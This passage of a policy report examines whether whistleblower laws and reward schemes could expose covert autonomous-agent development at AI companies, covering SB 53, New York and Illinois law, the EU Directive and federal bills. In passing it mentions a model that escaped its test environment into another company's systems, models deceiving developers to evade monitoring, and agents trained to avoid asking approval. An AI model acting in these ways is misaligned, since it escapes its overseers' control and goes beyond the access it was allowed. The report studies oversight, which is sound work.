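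Employees' habit of telling a manager first could help or hurt a verifier. If a few engineers were breaking the rule without permission, an internal report might lead the company to stop them. But if the company's leaders had ordered the work, the same report would warn them that an employee had noticed. They could then move the employee who reported it to another project and delete records before anyone outside the company had reason to investigate.

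### What a law can change

Lawmakers can do most about the last two steps of Near and Miceli's account, the choice of whom to tell and the expected result.

Whether employees expect a report to lead to action seems to matter a great deal. In the 1983 survey, 53 per cent of the employees who gave reasons for staying silent said that nothing would be done, while 37 per cent mentioned fear of reprisal. In 2010 the Board asked all its respondents what would be important in deciding whether to report. 97 per cent chose danger to people's lives, 90 per cent chose assurance that something would be done about the problem, 62 per cent chose protection from reprisal, and only 16 per cent chose a cash award, though studies of actual rewards are a better test of whether money matters. The 2010 answers are stated intentions, with the weaknesses described above, and people may not like to admit that they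 are afraid or want money. But the 1983 respondents were explaining real decisions, and they also mentioned inaction more often than reprisal.

A reporting office can easily lose this kind of trust. *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, from the American watchdog group POGO, cites an employment law firm's analysis, which found that the Office of Special Counsel referred only 27 of 2,535 disclosures for investigation in fiscal 2025. Some of the others may not have deserved investigation, but an employee who knew those odds might reasonably conclude that reporting was pointless. People have not stopped reporting so far, and the number of disclosures had already risen from 906 in fiscal 2012 to 1,757 in fiscal 2024, according to PEER, a group that supports public employees. Under a tool-only rule, the verifier would therefore need the power to investigate and would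 have to use it visibly.

A law can also provide a confidential channel and make sure employees know about it. In the 2010 survey, 80 per cent said confidentiality would be important to their decision whether to report. Among employees who said their agency had taught them their rights, 74 per cent thought the protections against reprisal were adequate, compared with 14 per cent of those who said it had not. Training may not explain the whole difference, because people who already trust their employer may remember its training more favourably.

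Retaliation is hard to prevent even where the law prohibits it. Federal law covers decisions such as dismissal, transfer and pay, but in 2010 the most common reprisal was being shunned by colleagues or managers, experienced by 64 per cent of those who reported a reprisal or threat. Half had received a poor appraisal, which an employer can usually justify on other grounds. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that the best predictors of retaliation may be features of the situation. This is mildly encouraging, because a law can influence a workplace more than it can influence the character of the people in it.

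Finally, a law can lower the amount of evidence a reporter needs. The Board urged agencies to welcome any reasonable suspicion without demanding absolute proof. This would be particularly important for AI staff who see only one stage of training. If the law protected reports based on reasonable suspicion, an engineer could report unexplained training records and leave the verifier to find out what they were for.

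### What a law cannot change

People's character and relationships don't reliably predict whether they report wrongdoing, and lawmakers mostly can't change them. Reviews of the research have found inconsistent links between people's moral values and whether they report. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found, to their surprise, that people closer to the wrongdoer were more likely to say they would report, although loyalty might be expected to keep them silent. Perhaps being close gives people better evidence or makes them feel more responsible. But the result concerns intentions, so it may not hold when reporting would actually send a friend to prison.

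A violator who hand-picks a loyal team has more control over these factors than the lawmaker does, so surveys of ordinary workplaces probably overestimate how many team members would report a violation.

### What is known about AI staff

There is little direct evidence about AI employees. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Fear of being blacklisted in the industry was cited by 42 per cent, and fear of losing shares in the company by 40 per cent. The 82 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it covers everything from a dangerous model to an exaggerated accuracy score, and someone who once kept quiet in a meeting might still report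 a crime. It is also unclear how well the respondents represent employees at the companies building the most advanced models.

AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* reports that many of the current and former staff it interviewed at those companies do not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which resembles what federal employees experienced. These interviews can identify problems but not show how common they are, because AIWI campaigns for stronger protections and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to it. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* also reports that workplace culture prevents engineers from acting on their concerns, and the researchers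 plan a larger survey to test this.

An anonymous survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University may provide better data. It asks staff at six leading companies about barriers to speaking up. However, AIWI told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that involved contacting employees about whistleblowing.

### Money, jobs, visas and belief

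Equity is the best-documented pressure. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His case shows that some people will risk a great deal of money, but not how many others signed. Equity may also discourage reporting without any threat from the employer. If exposing a violation would wipe out much of the company's value, an employee who reported it would lose money, as would every colleague who owned shares. This is an inference, because the Movchan survey asked about losing equity but not about losing it this way.

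The small job market can deter employees from reporting wrongdoing, but it can also protect them if they do. There are only a few leading AI companies, so an engineer whom they all regarded as disloyal would have few comparable places to go. But the best researchers are so scarce that employers struggle to replace them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that some of them have openly criticised company strategy and helped push OpenAI towards supporting regulation. Most people who could reveal a covert programme would lack that bargaining power, especially data-centre technicians and contract graders.

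Even well-paid staff have reasons to be careful about speaking out. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Earlier that year, it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that remaining staff take such a dismissal as a warning because almost nobody can prove it was retaliation. Contracts can have the same effect. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) said of a ban on criticising the company that even if it is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

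An engineer whose visa depends on their employer would probably be more cautious about reporting than a citizen in the same post, because they could lose both their job and their right to live in the country. Foreign staff could also find it harder to wait out a long legal case. These are inferences, as none of the surveys of AI workers described here gives separate figures for foreign staff.

Belief in the company's mission is the hardest pressure to assess. Staff who think their employer is the most responsible developer may excuse a violation because they fear that a worse company would otherwise win. Others may have joined because they take the dangers of AI seriously, and would feel betrayed by a secret programme. Both are guesses, but there is good evidence that concern about these dangers is widespread. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*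 (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

Signing that letter took much less courage than reporting an employer. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, so most signatories were agreeing with their bosses. A better indication of willingness to report came that September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns, according to Curi. They criticised their employer under their own names, although none of them had to reveal a secret.

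Employees may report wrongdoing out of resentment as well as commitment to a mission. In 2025 a self-described employee of the Chinese company Huawei anonymously accused one of its teams of copying rivals' models and presenting them as its own work. The writer complained of a double standard, because another team had struggled to train its models from scratch with less freedom and fewer resources. The account remains unproven, although outside researchers had already found a suspicious similarity between a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Huawei acknowledged only that it had referred to open-source work. The accusation was close to what a verifier would want to know, which is whether a company trained a model the way it claimed. The writer apparently resented how colleagues had been treated, and a covert programme that took chips and credit away from other teams could create the same resentment.

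## What protections and reporting channels do AI staff have today?

As of December 2026, legal protection for AI company employees who report their employer depends mainly on where they work and whether what they report is illegal. No law forbids building autonomous agents, so an employee who discovered a secret agent project might have nothing illegal to report. Some newer laws also protect warnings about danger, and some bills would do the same, but the broadest measure written for AI staff is still a bill.

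### The exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Much of the new law responds to events at OpenAI. Until May 2024, the company's exit paperwork allowed it to cancel shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise it. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused. After Vox published the story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the clause and the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then reported that company documents with similar terms carried his signature. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

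In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them. According to Sayidali and colleagues, they also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

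The following month, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US financial markets regulator that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected the right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit paperwork.

Other disputes are about why somebody lost a job. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said that he had sent the board a memo about weak security and that the company told him the memo had contributed to his firing. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the cause. It said he was fired for a leak, which he described as sharing a harmless planning document with outside researchers. OpenAI and the safety executive it fired in January 2026 also disagree about the reason. Outsiders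 can't determine who is right in either case, so it matters a great deal which side has to prove its account in court.

### Reporting a crime and reporting a danger

Most American laws protecting private-sector whistleblowers cover only reports of particular kinds of illegal conduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, may protect staff of a publicly traded AI company, but only if they report fraud against investors or a breach of securities rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. To be protected under the Act, an engineer who warned of a dangerous model would have to connect the danger to something investors had been misled about.

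That can be difficult because AI companies have few duties to breach. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, so a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to disclose it.

Another kind of law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if no one has broken the law. US federal employees have had this protection for decades. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Under the danger standard, she would have needed to explain what harm she expected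 and why, but not which statute the company was violating.

The danger standard still excludes vague fears. Federal courts consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. A general belief that autonomous agents threaten humanity would probably not be specific enough. An employee would have a much stronger case with evidence that a particular agent had repeatedly escaped its sandbox and that the company was about to connect it to the internet.

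Both kinds of law usually have a reasonable-belief standard, which protects a reporter who had good grounds for a concern even if it proves mistaken. By contrast, an older version of New York's general whistleblower law, quoted in a document from the New York State Courts, protected an employee only if the employer was actually breaking a law and the violation endangered the public, so an employee who made an honest mistake could lose protection. The current version requires only a reasonable belief in either a violation or a danger.

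### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its protections respond partly to the complaints from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, according to Booth's *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

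The law protects only a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A safety tester would normally qualify, but an engineer who trains models might not.

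A covered employee may report that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". That term means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as damage. The model must also do at least one of three things:

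- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The last two describe things that an autonomous agent might do, so a report about a secret AI agent could meet the definition. But the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the agent might do enormous damage, not just that it was secret and autonomous.

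A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The company may not retaliate against her or use a contract to stop her from reporting, a rule that directly addresses exit agreements like OpenAI's. It must also tell covered employees about these rights.

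If the company retaliates, she can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to, say, her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues. If she wins, the judge may also award legal fees.

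This burden of proof would help someone like the executive dismissed in January only if the law covered what she had reported. Her objections concerned a product launch and children's safety. They probably wouldn't count as warnings of a catastrophic risk, so she would also need to have reported a breach of SB 53.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the reporter monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If the reporter accuses an officer or director, that person does not receive the report. But an engineer who suspects a secret project may not know which executives approved it, so the report could alert one of them.

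Covered employees need only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel and have no protection under SB 53 if the company identified her.

### Is SB 53 too narrow?

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) argues that these limits make the law almost unusable. The law does not cover contractors, consultants, outside auditors or most employees. She thinks the catastrophe threshold is hard to apply and that companies will exploit every qualification in court. The law does not mention back pay or punitive damages, and it allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. It is also unclear whether Congress counts as a "federal authority".

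Legislators added some of these limits to answer opponents. They removed the bill's protection for contractors and narrowed several definitions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced eligibility and weakened safeguards.

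Luskin overstates a few limits of these protections. Whistleblowers need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, though she writes that they would have to show more than a good-faith concern. They don't have to prove the danger or wait for a disaster before reporting. Officials must also keep the names of staff who call the state hotline confidential during their initial review, which gives those callers some protection where Luskin finds little.

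Defenders of SB 53 can also point out that it adds to older law without replacing it. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects employees generally who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, and SB 53 states that staff who are not "covered" can use that section to report breaches of the new Act. Luskin herself notes that Californians may be able to sue under common law if an employer fires them for a reason that violates public policy.

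A broader defence of SB 53 is that it was only meant to be a beginning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls it a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for later policy. This defence is reasonable for the Act's disclosure rules but weaker for its whistleblower rules, because staff who do not qualify may stay silent and leave no evidence that the rules failed. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish annual summaries of reports from covered employees, but a low number of reports could mean either that companies behaved well or that few people dared to report.

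For detecting secret AI agent development, the most important criticism is that the definition of a covered employee is too narrow. The engineers who run agent training are the people most likely to see it, but section 1102.5 protects them only when they suspect an illegal act.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower clause, but an engineer in New York would probably still be better protected than one in California because of a general employment law.

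That law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*), covers all employees, including former ones, and individual contractors. They may report a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the danger need not involve a minimum number of deaths. Courts can order reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation. The law also bars employers from threatening to report a whistleblower to the immigration authorities, which could matter to foreign staff.

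Before going to a public body, the employee must normally tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This could be disastrous if the project is secret, but she may skip this step if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing, or that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence. A judge might later disagree with her, and could order her to pay the employer's legal costs if her case had no basis.

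Illinois combines both approaches. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also in force from 1 January 2027, copies most of SB 53's whistleblower section, including the narrow definition of a covered employee and the catastrophe threshold. It leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, court orders and legal fees. Its requirements for an anonymous internal channel are nearly identical to California's, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an improvement.

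The general Illinois Whistleblower Act is more useful to most staff. It protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency or a supervisor about a violation or a substantial and specific danger. State laws usually focus on illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues name only New York as an exception, but Illinois is also one.

The new AI law also adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for disclosing, in good faith, a violation of the AI law. Unlike the Act's general protections, this clause does not specify who must receive the information, so a court might apply it even to someone who went to a newspaper. But there will be fewer violations to disclose until 2028, when the duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts.

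### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and their motives do not matter. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. A whistleblower can also go straight to the authorities. If she then suffers harm at work, the employer must prove that her report was not the reason.

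The Directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The 2024 letter had asked AI companies for something similar. SB 53 and section 740 protect reports to officials and managers, but not to journalists.

Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has also covered AI staff who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models, had opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials and the sender exchange messages through an encrypted mailbox. For about the first eight months, people could therefore report a breach without being sure that the Directive protected them. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the AI Act was aimed at the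 rules for high-risk systems and would not have delayed this protection.

The Directive would still offer little help against a secret agent project. It protects reports of danger only if they also concern a breach of the law. The AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model is released or put into use, so a developer training an agent in secret might not be breaching it. The Directive also leaves national security to member states. An engineer in California could send the AI Office a tip, but EU law would probably not protect her from being fired.

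### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. It would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal AI technology. It would also protect reports of an "AI violation", meaning either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The Institute for Law & AI considers the protection of danger reports the bill's most important feature, because it would fill a gap in California's general law. Co-sponsor Chris Coons argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

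The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator or Congress, and would need only to reasonably believe what they reported. According to AIWI, remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal fees, but not punitive damages. An employer could not rely on an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute.

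*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and CARMA, another AI-risk organisation, proposes deleting the bill's phrase about failing to respond appropriately. The phrase is undefined, and an employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. If she reported before managers had decided what to do, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond.

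In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as essential. The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues welcome all three proposals but are more reserved about the Great American AI Act.

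A national AI law could also weaken protection if it displaced state rules without including equally good protections of its own, because California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### What companies promise their own staff

Company policies fill some of the gaps, at least on paper. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a comparison of the leading companies' whistleblowing systems, to which AIWI contributed. OpenAI was then the only company that had published its full policy, and the institute called on the others to do the same. OpenAI's policy, released in 2024, offers staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation.

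Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 covered a narrower set of concerns. Under it, the company promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, which went further than the American laws described above.

These promises could help an employee whose managers had broken the rules without the leadership's knowledge. They would be much less useful if the leaders had ordered a secret project, because the company would be investigating itself. The company could also change the policy. SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal reporting process but not to publish it, so outsiders cannot easily compare companies' processes.

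### An engineer who suspects a hidden agent project

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on the coding assistant of a privately owned frontier AI developer. She notices that another team is using a shared cluster to train a model that works for days on unrelated tasks and is penalized whenever it asks for approval. Her manager says the team is testing office software. She finds no mention of the project in the company's publications and suspects that the company is secretly building an autonomous agent.

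Her protection would depend on her location more than on the strength of her evidence.

| Law | Would it protect her report today? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, because managing safety risks is not part of her job |
| California's section 1102.5 | Only if she reasonably suspects an illegal act |
| New York's section 740, if she worked there | Yes, if she reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger, but she may have to tell a supervisor first |
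| Illinois Whistleblower Act, if she worked there | Yes, if she believes in good faith that there is such a danger |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Probably not, because the company is not publicly traded |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, if she worked in the EU | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passed it | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company is mishandling a substantial and specific danger |

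In California, her best hope is that the company has broken SB 53's disclosure rules. A large developer must follow its published safety framework, which has to cover risks from models used inside the company. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of those risks, and may not make materially misleading statements about how it manages them. If the company promised in its framework to assess the risks of every powerful internal model but never did so for the secret agent, she could report that failure under section 1102.5. But she would need to know both what the company had promised and what the other team had done, which compartmentalization might prevent.

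If she worked in New York, she would have to explain why this agent was dangerous rather than find a broken promise. Long training runs and penalties for asking permission show that the company wants an autonomous system, but not that the system is likely to hurt anyone. Her case would be much stronger if she had also seen the model break into other systems during training.

An employee at an AI company who copies training records as evidence could be sued for taking trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A warning about a lawful but dangerous project might not qualify.

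### What a tool-only rule would add

A tool-only rule would make the project itself illegal. The engineer could then use section 1102.5 without having to find a misleading statement, and she could also use the immunity for trade secrets. She would no longer have to predict a catastrophe or show that the agent was dangerous. In the United States, this change alone might protect more engineers than lowering SB 53's threshold would, because existing laws already protect many more people when they report illegal acts.

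The rule would need to be domestic law. Section 740, for example, defines "law" to include federal, state and local statutes, regulations and executive orders, but does not mention treaties. If governments agreed to a ban but never passed laws to carry it out, a court might decide that the engineer had reported no violation.

The law would also have to name the international verifier as a recipient of protected reports. SB 53 and section 740 protect reports to American authorities and to people inside the company, so an engineer who contacted an international verifier could lose protection even if her report was entirely true. The law would need separate exceptions for disclosing state secrets.

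Finally, legislators would have to decide how much evidence makes a suspicion reasonable. Many lawful projects may show the same warning signs as forbidden ones, and a judge might find that one ambiguous training run was not enough. The law could avoid some disputes by listing facts that always justify a report, such as many-step training missing from the verifier's register.

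## Do rewards bring forward more and better reports?

A reward can leave a whistleblower better off than before, while protection from retaliation can at best leave her no worse off. The United States has two large schemes that pay people for information about wrongdoing. Studies of what people do when offered money suggest that it matters more, at least in cases of corporate fraud, than a 2010 survey of federal employees implies. Few of those employees expected a cash award to influence them. Rewards would be harder to use against a secret AI agent project, because there may be no fine to share and the people who know most may already be rich.

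### How the two schemes work

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, runs a reward programme that Congress created in 2010. A whistleblower must come forward voluntarily with information from her own knowledge or analysis. If the information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, she receives 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected.

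The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how officials set the award percentage. They normally pay the full 30 per cent if that comes to no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower. Otherwise they pay more for significant information and continued help, and less for delay or involvement in the wrongdoing. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Under a similar scheme, an engineer who had worked on a covert agent programme could still receive a reduced award.

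The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company has defrauded it. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, and whistleblower suits produced more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments that year. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) puts the total under the Act since 1986, including cases that the government began itself, at more than $85 billion. The 2025 figures include a $1.6 billion verdict that is still under appeal, according to TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, so some of that money may never be paid.

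A whistleblower can continue a False Claims Act suit even if the Justice Department declines to join it. Such cases accounted for $2.29 billion in fiscal 2025, according to TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. This partly answers the fear that officials will do nothing. But the Act would apply to a secret AI agent project only if the company had also cheated the government, for example by falsely certifying in a federal contract that it built only tools.

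### The odds of being paid

In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips and granted awards to 48 people, less than 0.2 per cent of the number of tips. Excluding the roughly 12,000 tips sent by two individuals raises the share to about 0.3 per cent. Both percentages are rough, because awards usually relate to tips from earlier years. The odds are better for people who claim an award. The SEC turned down 275 claimants that year, so about one in seven of those who received a decision succeeded.

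The size of awards is also hard to predict. The table's figures come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026, to early August | $88 million | 27, of whom two received undisclosed amounts | About $3.5 million |

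The "historic low" in Wang's title holds only if the three largest awards of 2026 are excluded. Those three made up nearly 90 per cent of the money, and the other 22 known awards averaged about half a million dollars. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*), but awards for the full year were more than double those of 2025 (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). Awards may fall again, because they depend on what the SEC collects from wrongdoers. In fiscal 2026, enforcement actions fell to 348 and monetary relief to about $1.1 billion (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026).

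### Does money increase reporting?

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identifies who exposed each one. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and the False Claims Act therefore often applies, and 14 per cent in other industries. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed as a result.

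The comparison gives a rough estimate of how much a reward raises *p*, each informed person's yearly chance of reporting. For every 100 frauds that someone else exposed, employees exposed about 16 in the other industries and about 69 in healthcare. If auditors, journalists and regulators were equally good at finding fraud in both, the reward made employees about four times as likely to expose it. For a covert team of 20 with a *p* of 1 per cent, a fourfold increase would raise the chance of a report within a year from 18 to 56 per cent. If *p* were only 245 in a million, the higher of Grimes's two estimates, the chance would rise from 0.5 to 2 per cent. Such a reward would therefore help most where some people were already fairly willing to speak.

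The estimate could easily be wrong, because healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards. For instance, many clerks may handle a false bill. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021) dealt with this problem better by studying False Claims Act suits after federal appeals court rulings that changed whistleblowers' financial incentives. Stronger incentives led to more suits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

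A 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, also found that awards increase the volume of whistleblowing, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. Rewards may discourage wrongdoing too. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* says studies suggest that the SEC programme has reduced fraudulent financial reporting and deterred insider trading, though it calls these effects understudied.

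### When money displaces conscience

An old worry is that rewards turn a moral duty into a transaction, so that people who would have reported for nothing now consider whether the reward is large enough. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) tested several legal incentives on a panel of more than 2,000 employees and found that offering money could reduce their willingness to report, particularly when the misconduct already offended them and the reward was small. In such cases, a legal duty to report could work better.

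In *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017) found a related problem with reward schemes that pay only for frauds above a minimum size. In their experiment, people were less willing to report a fraud below the minimum than when no reward scheme existed. An award that depended on collecting a fine might have the same effect on an engineer who realised that nobody would ever collect one.

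Both studies asked people what they would do in imaginary cases. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) instead used real payments in a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers*, in which employees could expose lawbreaking that benefited their firm at the public's expense. Rewards made people considerably more likely to report and did not substantially displace their other motives. The prospect of being judged by the public encouraged whistleblowing when the public understood the harm, but discouraged it when the public was less aware of the harm.

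That last result suggests a risk for a tool-only rule, because many people would see a forbidden agent as a better version of a product they already use, and might think of the person who exposed it as a paid informer. Governments could reduce this risk by explaining publicly, before any violation occurs, why they banned such agents.

### Paying for reports of smuggled chips

The closest current model for rewarding reports about AI is a proposal to pay people who report chip smuggling. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Awards would be 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. Foreigners could claim them, which matters because most of these violations happen abroad. People could report anonymously, and officials would have 60 days to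 decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. The original bill required penalties above $1 million, but the Senate's version has no minimum. Under that version, the government "may" pay an award, so even a successful whistleblower would not be guaranteed one.

The bill is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which tracks the Senate bill, shows that it passed without opposition on 20 May and has since been held at the desk in the House. In July, Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named three other chip bills as likely to join the Senate's annual defence bill, but not this one. This bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

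The potential awards are large. IAPS calculates that a possible $1 billion fine against TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker whose chips reached Huawei through front companies, could have produced a $300 million reward. But IAPS concedes that smugglers often use small resellers in countries such as Malaysia, where American officials may struggle to collect anything, so people who know about those firms would have little financial reason to report them. Some may report anyway. In March 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip.

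### When there is no fine to share

Scher calls the SEC programme a direct model for rewarding reports of secret AI research. It could work reasonably well against a company that a court can fine, if the fines are large. California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent award would be only $300,000.

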